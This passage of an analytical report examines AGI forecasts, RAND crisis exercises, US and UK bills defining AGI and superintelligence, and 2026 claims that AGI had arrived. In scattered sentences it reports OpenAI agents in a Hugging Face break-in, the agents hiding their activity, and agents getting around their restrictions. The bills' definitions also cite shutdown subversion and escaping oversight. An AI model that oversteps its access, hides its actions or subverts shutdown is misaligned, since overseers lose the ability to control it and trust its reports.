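The weak question also shows how one odd requirement can decide the date. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, which said that GPT-3 had passed the pronoun test, GPT-4 the exam and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. That left only the fourth requirement, a video game from the 1980s. The rules require a single model to meet all four, but a newer model could presumably pass the first three. The arrival of "weakly general AI" would then depend largely on whether anyone runs the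 right test on the game.

In mid-2026, forecasters on another Metaculus question estimated that the first superintelligent AI would arrive 28.1 months after weak AGI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the stricter kind of general AI. No individual forecaster need believe this, since different groups answered the questions and median estimates can't simply be added. But a government that took all three forecasts at face value would prepare for superintelligence before general AI.

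Forecasts also change a great deal when the rules stay the same. The Decoder reported that the forecast date for weak AGI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. People also disagree under identical rules. In mid-2026, the range of forecasts for the stricter question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain some but far from all of the disagreement across the field. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

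None of these questions requires a system to choose its own goals. The survey's word "unaided" implies working without human help, and the stricter Metaculus question requires the robot to assemble the car autonomously, but the weak question requires neither. A regulator concerned mainly with autonomous systems therefore can't take a date directly from any of these forecasts. METR's time horizons are closer to what that regulator needs.

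### RAND's crisis exercises

Finding out whether a definition of AGI affects policy advice as well as forecast dates requires watching people give advice. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come fairly close to this. Participants play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the President.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. First, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company asks the government for support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. The participants must decide how far to believe each claim, and what to do if it is true.

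Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, explain that each run in the series lasts two hours and has ten to 16 participants, who need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then search the notes for the judgements on which participants' advice depended. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours each, that is about 13 people per run, so Two Moonshots probably had around 80 places across its runs.

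RAND chooses participants for their careers and knowledge. Smith and colleagues' scenario had 50 participants over four runs, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. These groups are much better informed than a sample of the public, but many of the people playing cabinet members had never advised a cabinet member.

Predd and colleagues found that recommendations in Two Moonshots depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. A participant who thinks of AGI as software that can do most office work might expect American companies to lose some business and then catch up if China gets it six months early. Another, who thinks of AGI as a system that can do AI research and improve itself, might worry that six months would be enough for China to build a lead that nobody can close. The two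 could agree on every fact in the intelligence report and still recommend very different actions to the President.

Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, so urgent that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. Views about danger also mattered. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

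Sarma and colleagues write that recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the assumed warning time. Predd and colleagues are more restrained in their summary, describing a dependence without giving its size or the number of people on each side.

A bigger problem with treating the exercises as proof that definitions change advice is that RAND did not assign the definitions. Participants brought their own, along with their other beliefs about China, technology and war. Someone might have defined AGI as a decisive weapon because they already favoured a tough policy. RAND could test the effect of definitions by telling half the groups that AGI means software for office work and the other half that it means a system able to do AI research. If the second half then recommended more drastic action, the briefing would be the likely reason.

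The definition also mattered less when the crisis was more concrete. In Smith and colleagues' scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Participants' advice depended on who was responsible. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, while an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They did not need to decide whether the attacking software was AGI. In Two Moonshots, there was no physical damage and the emergency consisted of two claims about AGI, so the meaning of the term had far more influence.

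### The public and the law

None of the studies above shows how the term itself affects public opinion. To measure this, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask both halves the same question, such as whether the government should license the most powerful systems, changing only "AI" to "AGI" or "superintelligence" for one half. Comparing two ordinary polls isn't enough, because they usually differ in the date, the sample and the rest of the question. The same problem affects any comparison of public opinion before and after the US order that renamed AI in late 2026.

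Small changes in wording could well matter. According to the critique of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the institute's 2023 survey on existential risk found that changing a question's wording changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000, enough to turn one chance in 20 into one in 15 million. But that result is about estimating a tiny or unfamiliar risk, and it doesn't show whether people fear "AGI" more than "AI".

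There is also little evidence that a definition changes how legislators vote, though it plainly changes which systems a law covers. A recommendation to an imaginary President in a two-hour exercise can't settle the question, because real officials have lawyers, budgets, constituents and more time.

Opinions about which definition policymakers should use are easier to find. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a workshop whose participants thought benchmark-based definitions were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to focus on systems that can automate much of research and development, work autonomously for long periods, or affect military outcomes. This gives some support to the claim that policy discussion has moved toward autonomy, but autonomy was only one of their three alternatives, and they didn't require systems to have self-directed goals.

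Sarma and colleagues suggest relying less on the term AGI. They distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside one company, from when it is widely used and when it affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories, for example, did not show large productivity gains until two to four decades after they first adopted electricity, although software can spread much faster.

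On this view, a safety regulator should act when a dangerous capability exists, while a labour ministry can wait for changes in employment. The review proposes specific signs that should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or doing more than half of AI research. These signs are still hard to measure, given the limits of METR's time horizons, but they would at least focus officials' debates on what a system did.

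## Bills in the US and UK that define AGI and superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Since July 2025, members of the US Congress have proposed three different legal definitions of AGI or superintelligence, only one of which requires autonomy. Congress has also passed a law that uses the term "artificial general intelligence" without defining it. These texts followed two years of hearings in which senators heard about what AI might become but did not settle on definitions of the terms.

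### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026) analysed all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, covering about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of their testimony into themes.

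Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' success with it serves the country's values. Senators adopted these beliefs, often without the witnesses' qualifications. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

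The computer scientist Stuart Russell, later Musk's expert witness, testified at the second hearing. In written testimony, Russell (2023) described AGI as machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". He told the senators AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which Leach calculates is over 200 times the value of the US stock market. Russell's definition doesn't mention autonomy, and the word "every" makes it very hard to satisfy. Later bills also use "match or exceed", but with "most" or "a broad range" in place of "every".

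The belief that AI is unstoppable matters most for legislation. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach argues that this belief made it easy for senators to avoid the hard work of limiting the technology.

The study has some weaknesses. Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each belief appeared or was disputed. Leach also writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but the paper lists only eight of the 21 purely in that category, or 13 counting everyone with a present or past tie to the industry, such as Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and Russell had both signed an open letter that year calling for a pause of at least six months, so the senators did hear from people who wanted to slow down. Leach's claim that AI models only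 copy and never learn is also hard to reconcile with systems that work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

In 2025, after the hearings, Blumenthal co-sponsored a bill that would keep companies from releasing their largest models until they cooperated with government testing.

### AGI in a defence law

Senator Rounds introduced the first of these bills, S. 2604, in the U.S. Senate in July 2025. It defines AGI by a system's "potential" to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, and contrasts such systems with narrow ones designed for specific tasks.

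"Potential" could mean two things here. A model might already be able to do most tasks, although nobody has yet asked it to, which is how "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al.) uses the word. Or it might lack the ability now but be likely to gain it with more training, in which case nearly every large model would count. The ambiguity matters little in S. 2604, because the bill would only set up a committee, but it would be a serious problem in a criminal law.

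The bill treats AGI mainly as a technology that the armed forces should acquire and that enemies could use against them. The committee would plan how the Defense Department should adopt AGI, including ways to pay for it, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. It would also devise "counter-artificial general intelligence strategies". The bill calls for ethical guardrails but doesn't mention loss of control over AGI.

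A revised provision for this committee became law on December 18, 2025, as section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (AGORA, 2025) renames it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and requires it to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. The enacted version drops the definition of AGI but still defines "innovation ecosystem".

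Without a definition, readers have to guess which systems some passages of the law cover. For example, the committee must study the effects of bringing "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence" into military networks. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) paraphrase this as "advanced AI or AGI", which may well be what Congress meant. But in European law "general-purpose AI" includes ordinary chatbots, so a committee that used that meaning would spend its time on software the Pentagon can already buy.

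Section 1535 also covers people's ability to override AI, which S. 2604 left out. The committee must propose guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". It must also assess how AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it through technical or other controls. The law requires the committee to study human override but doesn't guarantee that anyone will have it. If the committee found that a missile-defence system worked too fast for anyone to overrule, it could comply with the law by reporting this to Congress.

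Autonomy therefore entered this law through the committee's tasks, while the definition of AGI, which had never required autonomy, disappeared.

Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the committee will achieve much unless its members push it. It has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months, so it might hold three or four meetings before its report is due in January 2027. Its very senior members may delegate the work to subordinates who would avoid the difficult disagreements. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans. By the end of June, three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, no public document showed whether the committee existed.

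### Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all three of these characteristics:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
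2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially change or improve its own functions, independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The second condition requires only roughly human-level ability, far below what Bostrom means by superintelligence. The bill uses "superintelligence" to mean something closer to an autonomous AGI that might escape.

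This definition supports the claim that the meaning has moved toward autonomy better than any other American one. It still doesn't require self-directed goals, since a person could set the "broad objectives". The bill also defines AI itself as technology that works toward "human-defined objectives", a phrase much like one the EU removed from its own draft. A company whose system had invented its own goals might argue that the system was not legally AI. The argument is weak, because the company would have set some objective during training, but a drafter could easily rule it out.

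The bill mentions unintended goals in a different definition, that of a "loss-of-control scenario". This definition lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. They include pursuing goals different from those that designers or operators intended, operating beyond the intended scope, and subverting a shutdown mechanism. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet several of these criteria. But the list also includes deviating from rules that the designers established, so a shop's chatbot would meet the definition if it offered a refund against its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase much more narrowly. Officials who collected incidents under the bill's wording would have to find the few dangerous cases among a very large number of reports.

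The bill's duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, whether or not the system meets either definition. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

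The definition of superintelligence mostly sets what the programme would look for. Officials would test models for dangerous behaviour, including by having people try to get around their safeguards, and advise Congress on whether any system could become superintelligent. If that seemed likely, they would draw up options, "including potential nationalization". They would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

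This arrangement is sensible because a company would know its duties without having to decide whether it had built a superintelligence. But a developer could build a system that met all three conditions and still have no duties, if it trained the system efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. The threshold would also be hard to change. The Energy Secretary could propose a new one, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

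MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill, and welcomes its requirement that companies disclose information before release and its consideration of nationalisation. The paper's main criticisms are that the bill doesn't require disclosure before training or internal use and doesn't address superintelligence built in other countries. The gap on internal use matters because a model that OpenAI had not released carried out most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident.

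The bill's wording is a little better on this point than MIRI suggests. It counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, and officials can ask any covered developer for information. However, it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that it had no obligations under the bill until its training run had passed that number. The bill's ban on releasing a model without complying covers only access outside the company.

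As of mid-2026, the bill's latest recorded action was its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, according to *S. 2938* on the legislation tracker Legisletter.

### From a public statement to a ban

In October 2025, a month after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence. You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* explains the term as AI that substantially exceeds human cognitive performance across essentially every domain. This definition is close to Bostrom's and far more demanding than the bill's, and it doesn't require autonomy.

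The Statement calls for the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. This matters little in a declaration that people sign to show concern, but a law with the same conditions would need someone with the authority to decide that both had been met.

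The Statement reached Congress in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders quoted it in a bill about data centres. The draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) attributes the words to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders. The bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop new construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 25. Sanders was worried about superintelligence, but his bill would restrict data centres, which an inspector can identify without having to assess cognition.

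Legislators in Britain have also proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on September 8 that the bills in both countries responded to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. The British bill has not become law. Passing it would be a big change for a country whose main official term, "frontier AI", brought developers no legal duties. It could also matter well beyond Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

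The US and UK bills share an aim but may not forbid the same systems. Even the two US Senate bills that define superintelligence cover very different things.

### Sanders and Casar's "or"

On September 3, 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They had not yet released the full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. A short summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two ways for a system to count as superintelligence. Either is enough:

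- It has, or "can easily be modified" to have, capabilities that match or exceed human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Much of the first condition's wording also appears in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, where human-level breadth is one of three requirements for a superintelligence. In this bill, that breadth is enough by itself, and "a broad range" replaces "most". A system can be illegal even if it has no autonomy and cannot change itself.

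The second condition doesn't mention autonomy either, but it may require some, because a system that can "execute" a plan to disempower humanity presumably has to act. If a person carried out every step on the model's advice, a defence lawyer would say that the person had executed the plan.

The sponsors described the ban in several ways. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that adds a third group to the ban, systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". In the summary, a new federal agency would have companies remove that ability. The difference matters to a developer who finds such behaviour in a model, because the model would already be illegal under the statement but would only need fixing under the summary.

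The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23 seems narrower than their summary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the first condition now covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only equalled people would not meet it. The second condition covers a system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment.

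Autonomy was still a large part of Sanders's argument for the ban, although the ban's first condition is about ability. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), he asked whether people really wanted an intelligence that "could act independently of human control".

In a separate pause, the bill would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That work could restart only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

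This threshold is practically the EU's and a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text takes:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

Sanders and Casar would halt work on this model. Hawley and Blumenthal would ask nothing of its developer.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a category that is harder to define. These characteristics include helping people design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. It is sensible to watch for deception, but banning every system capable of it would be drastic, because the ban would cover any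 chatbot that can play a bluffing game.

The bill had no number on the day it was introduced, and Cappelletti wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans. This bill and S. 2938 will both lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

### Four systems under the definitions

Four hypothetical systems show how much the definitions differ. The first is a model that answers questions at expert level in most fields but acts only when prompted. The second is a coding agent that can work alone for a week but is set up only to write software. The third is an agent that can work alone for weeks on most kinds of office work at expert level, but its developer has blocked its access to its own code and weights. The fourth is the same agent with that access.

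| Definition | Expert model that waits for prompts | Autonomous coding agent | Broad autonomous agent | Broad agent that can modify itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 (AGI) | Yes | Doubtful: "potential" | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1535 (AGI) | No definition to apply | No definition to apply | No definition to apply | No definition to apply |
| S. 2938 (superintelligence) | Doubtful: "easily be modified" | Doubtful: "easily be modified" | Doubtful: "potentially" and "easily be modified" | Yes, if the changes could plausibly defeat oversight |
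| Sanders and Casar's summary | Yes | Doubtful: "easily be modified" | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, as reported | Depends which humans it must beat | Probably not | Depends which humans it must beat | Depends which humans it must beat |
| Superintelligence Statement | No | No | No | No |

The Statement covers none of the four, because an expert-level system doesn't substantially exceed human experts, while the sponsors' summary covers at least three. Someone who supports the Statement and signs it could therefore be surprised by what a ban on "superintelligence" would forbid.

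Whether the coding agent counts is doubtful in three rows because the answer depends on how it was built. Many coding agents are general models with instructions to stick to software. An engineer can delete those instructions in a minute, so such an agent "can easily be modified" to do most other work. If the developer had instead trained it almost entirely on code, giving it other skills would take months and a lot of money, so it could not "easily" be modified. Under Sanders and Casar's second condition, a coding agent could also count without being able to do other work, if it were good enough at hacking to cripple a country's power and communications.

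The expert model meets only the second of the three conditions in S. 2938. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon writing a loop that keeps prompting the model and lets it edit its own instructions. If the model can then finish week-long projects, it also meets the first condition, and the edits might satisfy the third. Whether the original model was already a superintelligence under the bill depends on whether an afternoon's work counts as easy. The bill sets no limit in hours or dollars, and a small firm might need half a year for work that takes OpenAI an afternoon.

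The third system is the hardest to classify. The third condition in S. 2938 is that a system can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" defeat oversight. The lock on the agent's code prevents such changes today, but the agent might be able to make them if somebody removed the lock or if it found a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did with their restrictions in July. If that possibility is enough, nearly every capable agent meets the condition, and the definition in effect requires only breadth and autonomy. A court could instead require proof that the agent had changed itself, but the condition would then exclude most systems until after they had done so, when it could be too late to act.

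For the "as reported" row, the bill would have to specify which humans AI is compared with, such as average adults or experts. A model with expert-level skill in medicine and tax law outperforms the average adult in both fields but only equals a good doctor or accountant. OpenAI's charter has the same gap, because it uses the word "humans" without specifying which humans AI must outperform.

Regardless of these doubts, a developer would have the same duties under S. 2938 for all four systems if they took the same amount of computation to train.

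### Is the ban too broad?

Supporters of a wide definition think it is dangerous to wait for proof. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

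If they are right, a law that applied only to systems meeting three conditions at once would be a poor safeguard. A system might meet the last condition during a training run, and nobody would know until it had used the new ability. A ban on broad human-level ability would stop developers earlier, when mistakes are still easy to correct.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would ban AI already in use, which by the sponsors' own account has the prohibited traits. This is convincing as a criticism of the September 3 summary, because leading models do match people across a broad range of tasks, and OpenAI's president has called one of them AGI. It is also convincing if the bill bans any system that can deceive people, since Sanders's announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hide what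 they were doing.

The criticism is weaker against the reported text of the first condition, which requires a system to outperform people in most domains. The recent models that Epoch AI tried on its own work fell short of its standard for employees. That could change quickly, though, and a court would reach a different answer if it looked at exam questions than if it looked at a month of office work.

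Supporters might reply that the country needs the law even more if today's systems already qualify. That position is coherent, but Casar described a different bill when he told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". Legislators should know whether they are voting to stop a future system from being built or to withdraw products that hundreds of millions of people use. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

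### Evasion and incentives

A definition that joins its conditions with "and" is easier to avoid, because a company needs to remove only one property. Under S. 2938, for example, it could block an agent's access to its own code. If the block worked, this would be a good result, and Aguirre's liability rules are meant to encourage such choices.

A company could claim to have removed autonomy by selling a passive model while a partner sells the loop that makes it autonomous. The phrase "can easily be modified" covers this case, and the definition would be nearly useless without it. But the phrase also removes much of the incentive to leave autonomy out, because almost any passive model is easy to put in a loop. A better definition would depend on how long a competent engineer would need to make the change and how much it would cost, so that a company could qualify for the exemption by making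 the change difficult.

The definition in Sanders and Casar's bill is much harder to avoid because it uses "or". Once a model is capable enough at enough tasks, restricting what it may do would not make it legal. This is also the definition's main disadvantage for anyone most worried about loss of control. The bill might ban a broad enough version of Bengio's Scientist AI, which would only estimate probabilities, as well as an unsupervised agent of the same ability. A developer facing the same penalty for both would have no legal reason to build the safer one.

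A small but dangerous model could fall below the compute thresholds in both bills. The ban in Sanders and Casar's bill would still apply to it, but the pause would not. None of the provisions that carry a penalty in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would apply.

### Who could enforce a ban?

Evaluators can't let a system try to disempower humanity, so they would have to test related skills, such as hacking, persuasion and designing weapons. Somebody would then have to judge whether those skills together were enough to disempower humanity, and honest experts could easily disagree. "Undermining the U.S. government" is even vaguer, since people have applied the phrase to everything from armed revolt to misleading advertisements.

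Criminal penalties would depend on those judgements. Sanders and Casar's summary lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. A prosecutor can have a laboratory measure how far somebody has enriched uranium, but has no comparable measurement for these judgements. Published tests with pass marks would help a great deal, and the proposed department could write them.

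S. 2938, by contrast, has a clear trigger, but its minimum fine is low for a large company. At $1 million a day, the fine comes to $365 million a year, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in within three days. A company that expected to earn billions from an early release might pay the minimum, although the bill sets no maximum and a court could impose far more.

Neither bill could stop a developer in another country. Opponents of restrictions often argue that China would keep developing AI while American companies waited. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and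 said he thought "we can do that again now".

The treaty those two leaders signed in 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which inspectors could identify and count. Inspectors could also count large data centres and the chips inside them, but not systems that match people "across a broad range of domains". The two governments would first have to agree on a translation of that phrase. On the day the bill came out, Representative Ro Khanna asked for something more modest than a ban, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

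## AGI declared and AI renamed, September to December 2026

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and news outlets reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought AGI had arrived. By the end of the month, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so the official name for the AI that most offices already used was also the name for what the legislators wanted to ban.

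### Claims that AGI had arrived

Brockman worded his claim fairly cautiously. He told a press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. Constantin reports that Brockman left readers to decide whether the model qualified, then added, "I think we're there."

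Brockman named no test that would settle the matter. He praised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and its ability to operate a person's computer, filling out forms and moving between web pages "often at superhuman speed". That ability matters for autonomy because a model that can click and type doesn't need a person to carry out its advice, but Brockman didn't present it as a requirement for AGI. The definition Constantin attributes to OpenAI, "generally smarter than humans", leaves out the charter's "highly autonomous".

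Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The two men's views are compatible, since someone can think that Astra meets a loose definition of AGI and that meeting it hardly matters, but it is odd for a company to announce a milestone that its chief executive considers marketing.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on September 7 that "AGI has arrived". He gave no criterion either. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells chips for building such systems, so his statement is weak evidence about Astra.

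A year earlier, Brockman's claim could have started a costly contract dispute with Microsoft, but the companies had removed AGI from their contract in April. OpenAI's narrower "critical" threshold for cybersecurity had more practical effect. OpenAI had said that Astra reached it, and Constantin reports that both versions of the model block its most advanced hacking abilities. US officials also reviewed Astra before its release and, by Brockman's account, asked for no changes. The review was voluntary, under a framework that expressly excludes any power to clear a model in advance.

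### What the claims looked like beside proposed tests

On September 10, the AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra's results with tests others had proposed.

Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use ordinary software. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures would impress someone who thinks of AGI as brilliant reasoning more than someone who thinks of it as finishing office work unaided. The scores alone also don't show whether people would do better.

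The society had little evidence on some of the older proposals. Its evidence on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed components of intelligence. The comparison also includes ten very different tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed. They considered success at eight or more to be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus cited the tasks in his reply to Huang.

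The society also questioned which system deserved the credit. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. OpenAI said that an unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and checked it. Outside experts had not yet examined the proof when the society wrote. Even if the proof is right, it is better evidence of OpenAI's capabilities than of Astra's, just as Nilsson's 1,500 job-specific programs could have automated every job without any of them being general.

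Researchers who discussed the claims had different criteria for AGI. Musser (2026) interviewed three of them for the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and *Information Age* interviewed two.

| Speaker | View | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Astra is probably AGI | None given |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI has arrived | None given |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Doubts that Astra is AGI | Matching all human cognitive abilities |
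| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | Does not believe Astra is AGI | No stable one exists |
| Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET Foundation | Astra lacks a creative spark | Creativity, among other things |
| Joscha Bach, California Institute for Machine Consciousness | Today's systems fall short | Learning and reasoning well from much less data |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | AGI arrived years ago | Generality, at any level of skill |

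Walsh said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone probably could, but a single childish failure would rule out AGI only because Walsh's standard is "all" human abilities. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because such intelligence has to be general.

Johnson mainly objected to OpenAI's definitions. The charter relies on "economically valuable work", which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and neither the charter nor the phrase "smarter than humans" makes clear which humans it means. These criticisms are fair, but if no stable definition exists, as she argues, the natural conclusion is that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI, which counts against a confident "no" as much as a confident "yes".

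Agüera y Arcas repeated the case he and Norvig had made in 2023, and stressed that language was the decisive step because a system that handles it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. By his standard, Astra is much better than its predecessors but no more an AGI than they were.

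None of the five researchers used autonomy as their test for AGI. Goertzel's omission is the most striking, because the book he edited in the 2000s had described AGI as having "autonomous self-control". In 2026, he complained that Astra only did things he could already do himself, but faster.

### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

Trump had disliked the name "artificial intelligence" since at least July 2025, when he said the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". Hendrix (2026) reports in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that Trump floated "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, polled his followers on several names on September 19, 2026, and told the United Nations General Assembly three days later that all US documents would use "Super Intelligence".

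On September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, officials in the executive branch must write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", and shorten it to "SI" instead of "AI". They also may not recognise the old terms "in any applicable setting".

The definition covers much more ordinary technology than the name suggests. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes it as the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute. That statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives", which includes spam filters and programs that suggest films.

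A lawyer could argue that a system with its own goals is not Super Intelligence under this definition, but the argument is as weak as it is under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The definition doesn't require a system to be autonomous, general or even good at its task.

The order's stated reason concerns only "today's frontier systems", which it credits with unlocking new forms of creativity and helping Americans achieve what was previously impossible in science and medicine. Trump gave a simpler reason, that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. Neither reason justifies renaming basic software such as spam filters. An order limited to frontier models would have fit the stated reason better, but someone would have had to decide which models qualified.

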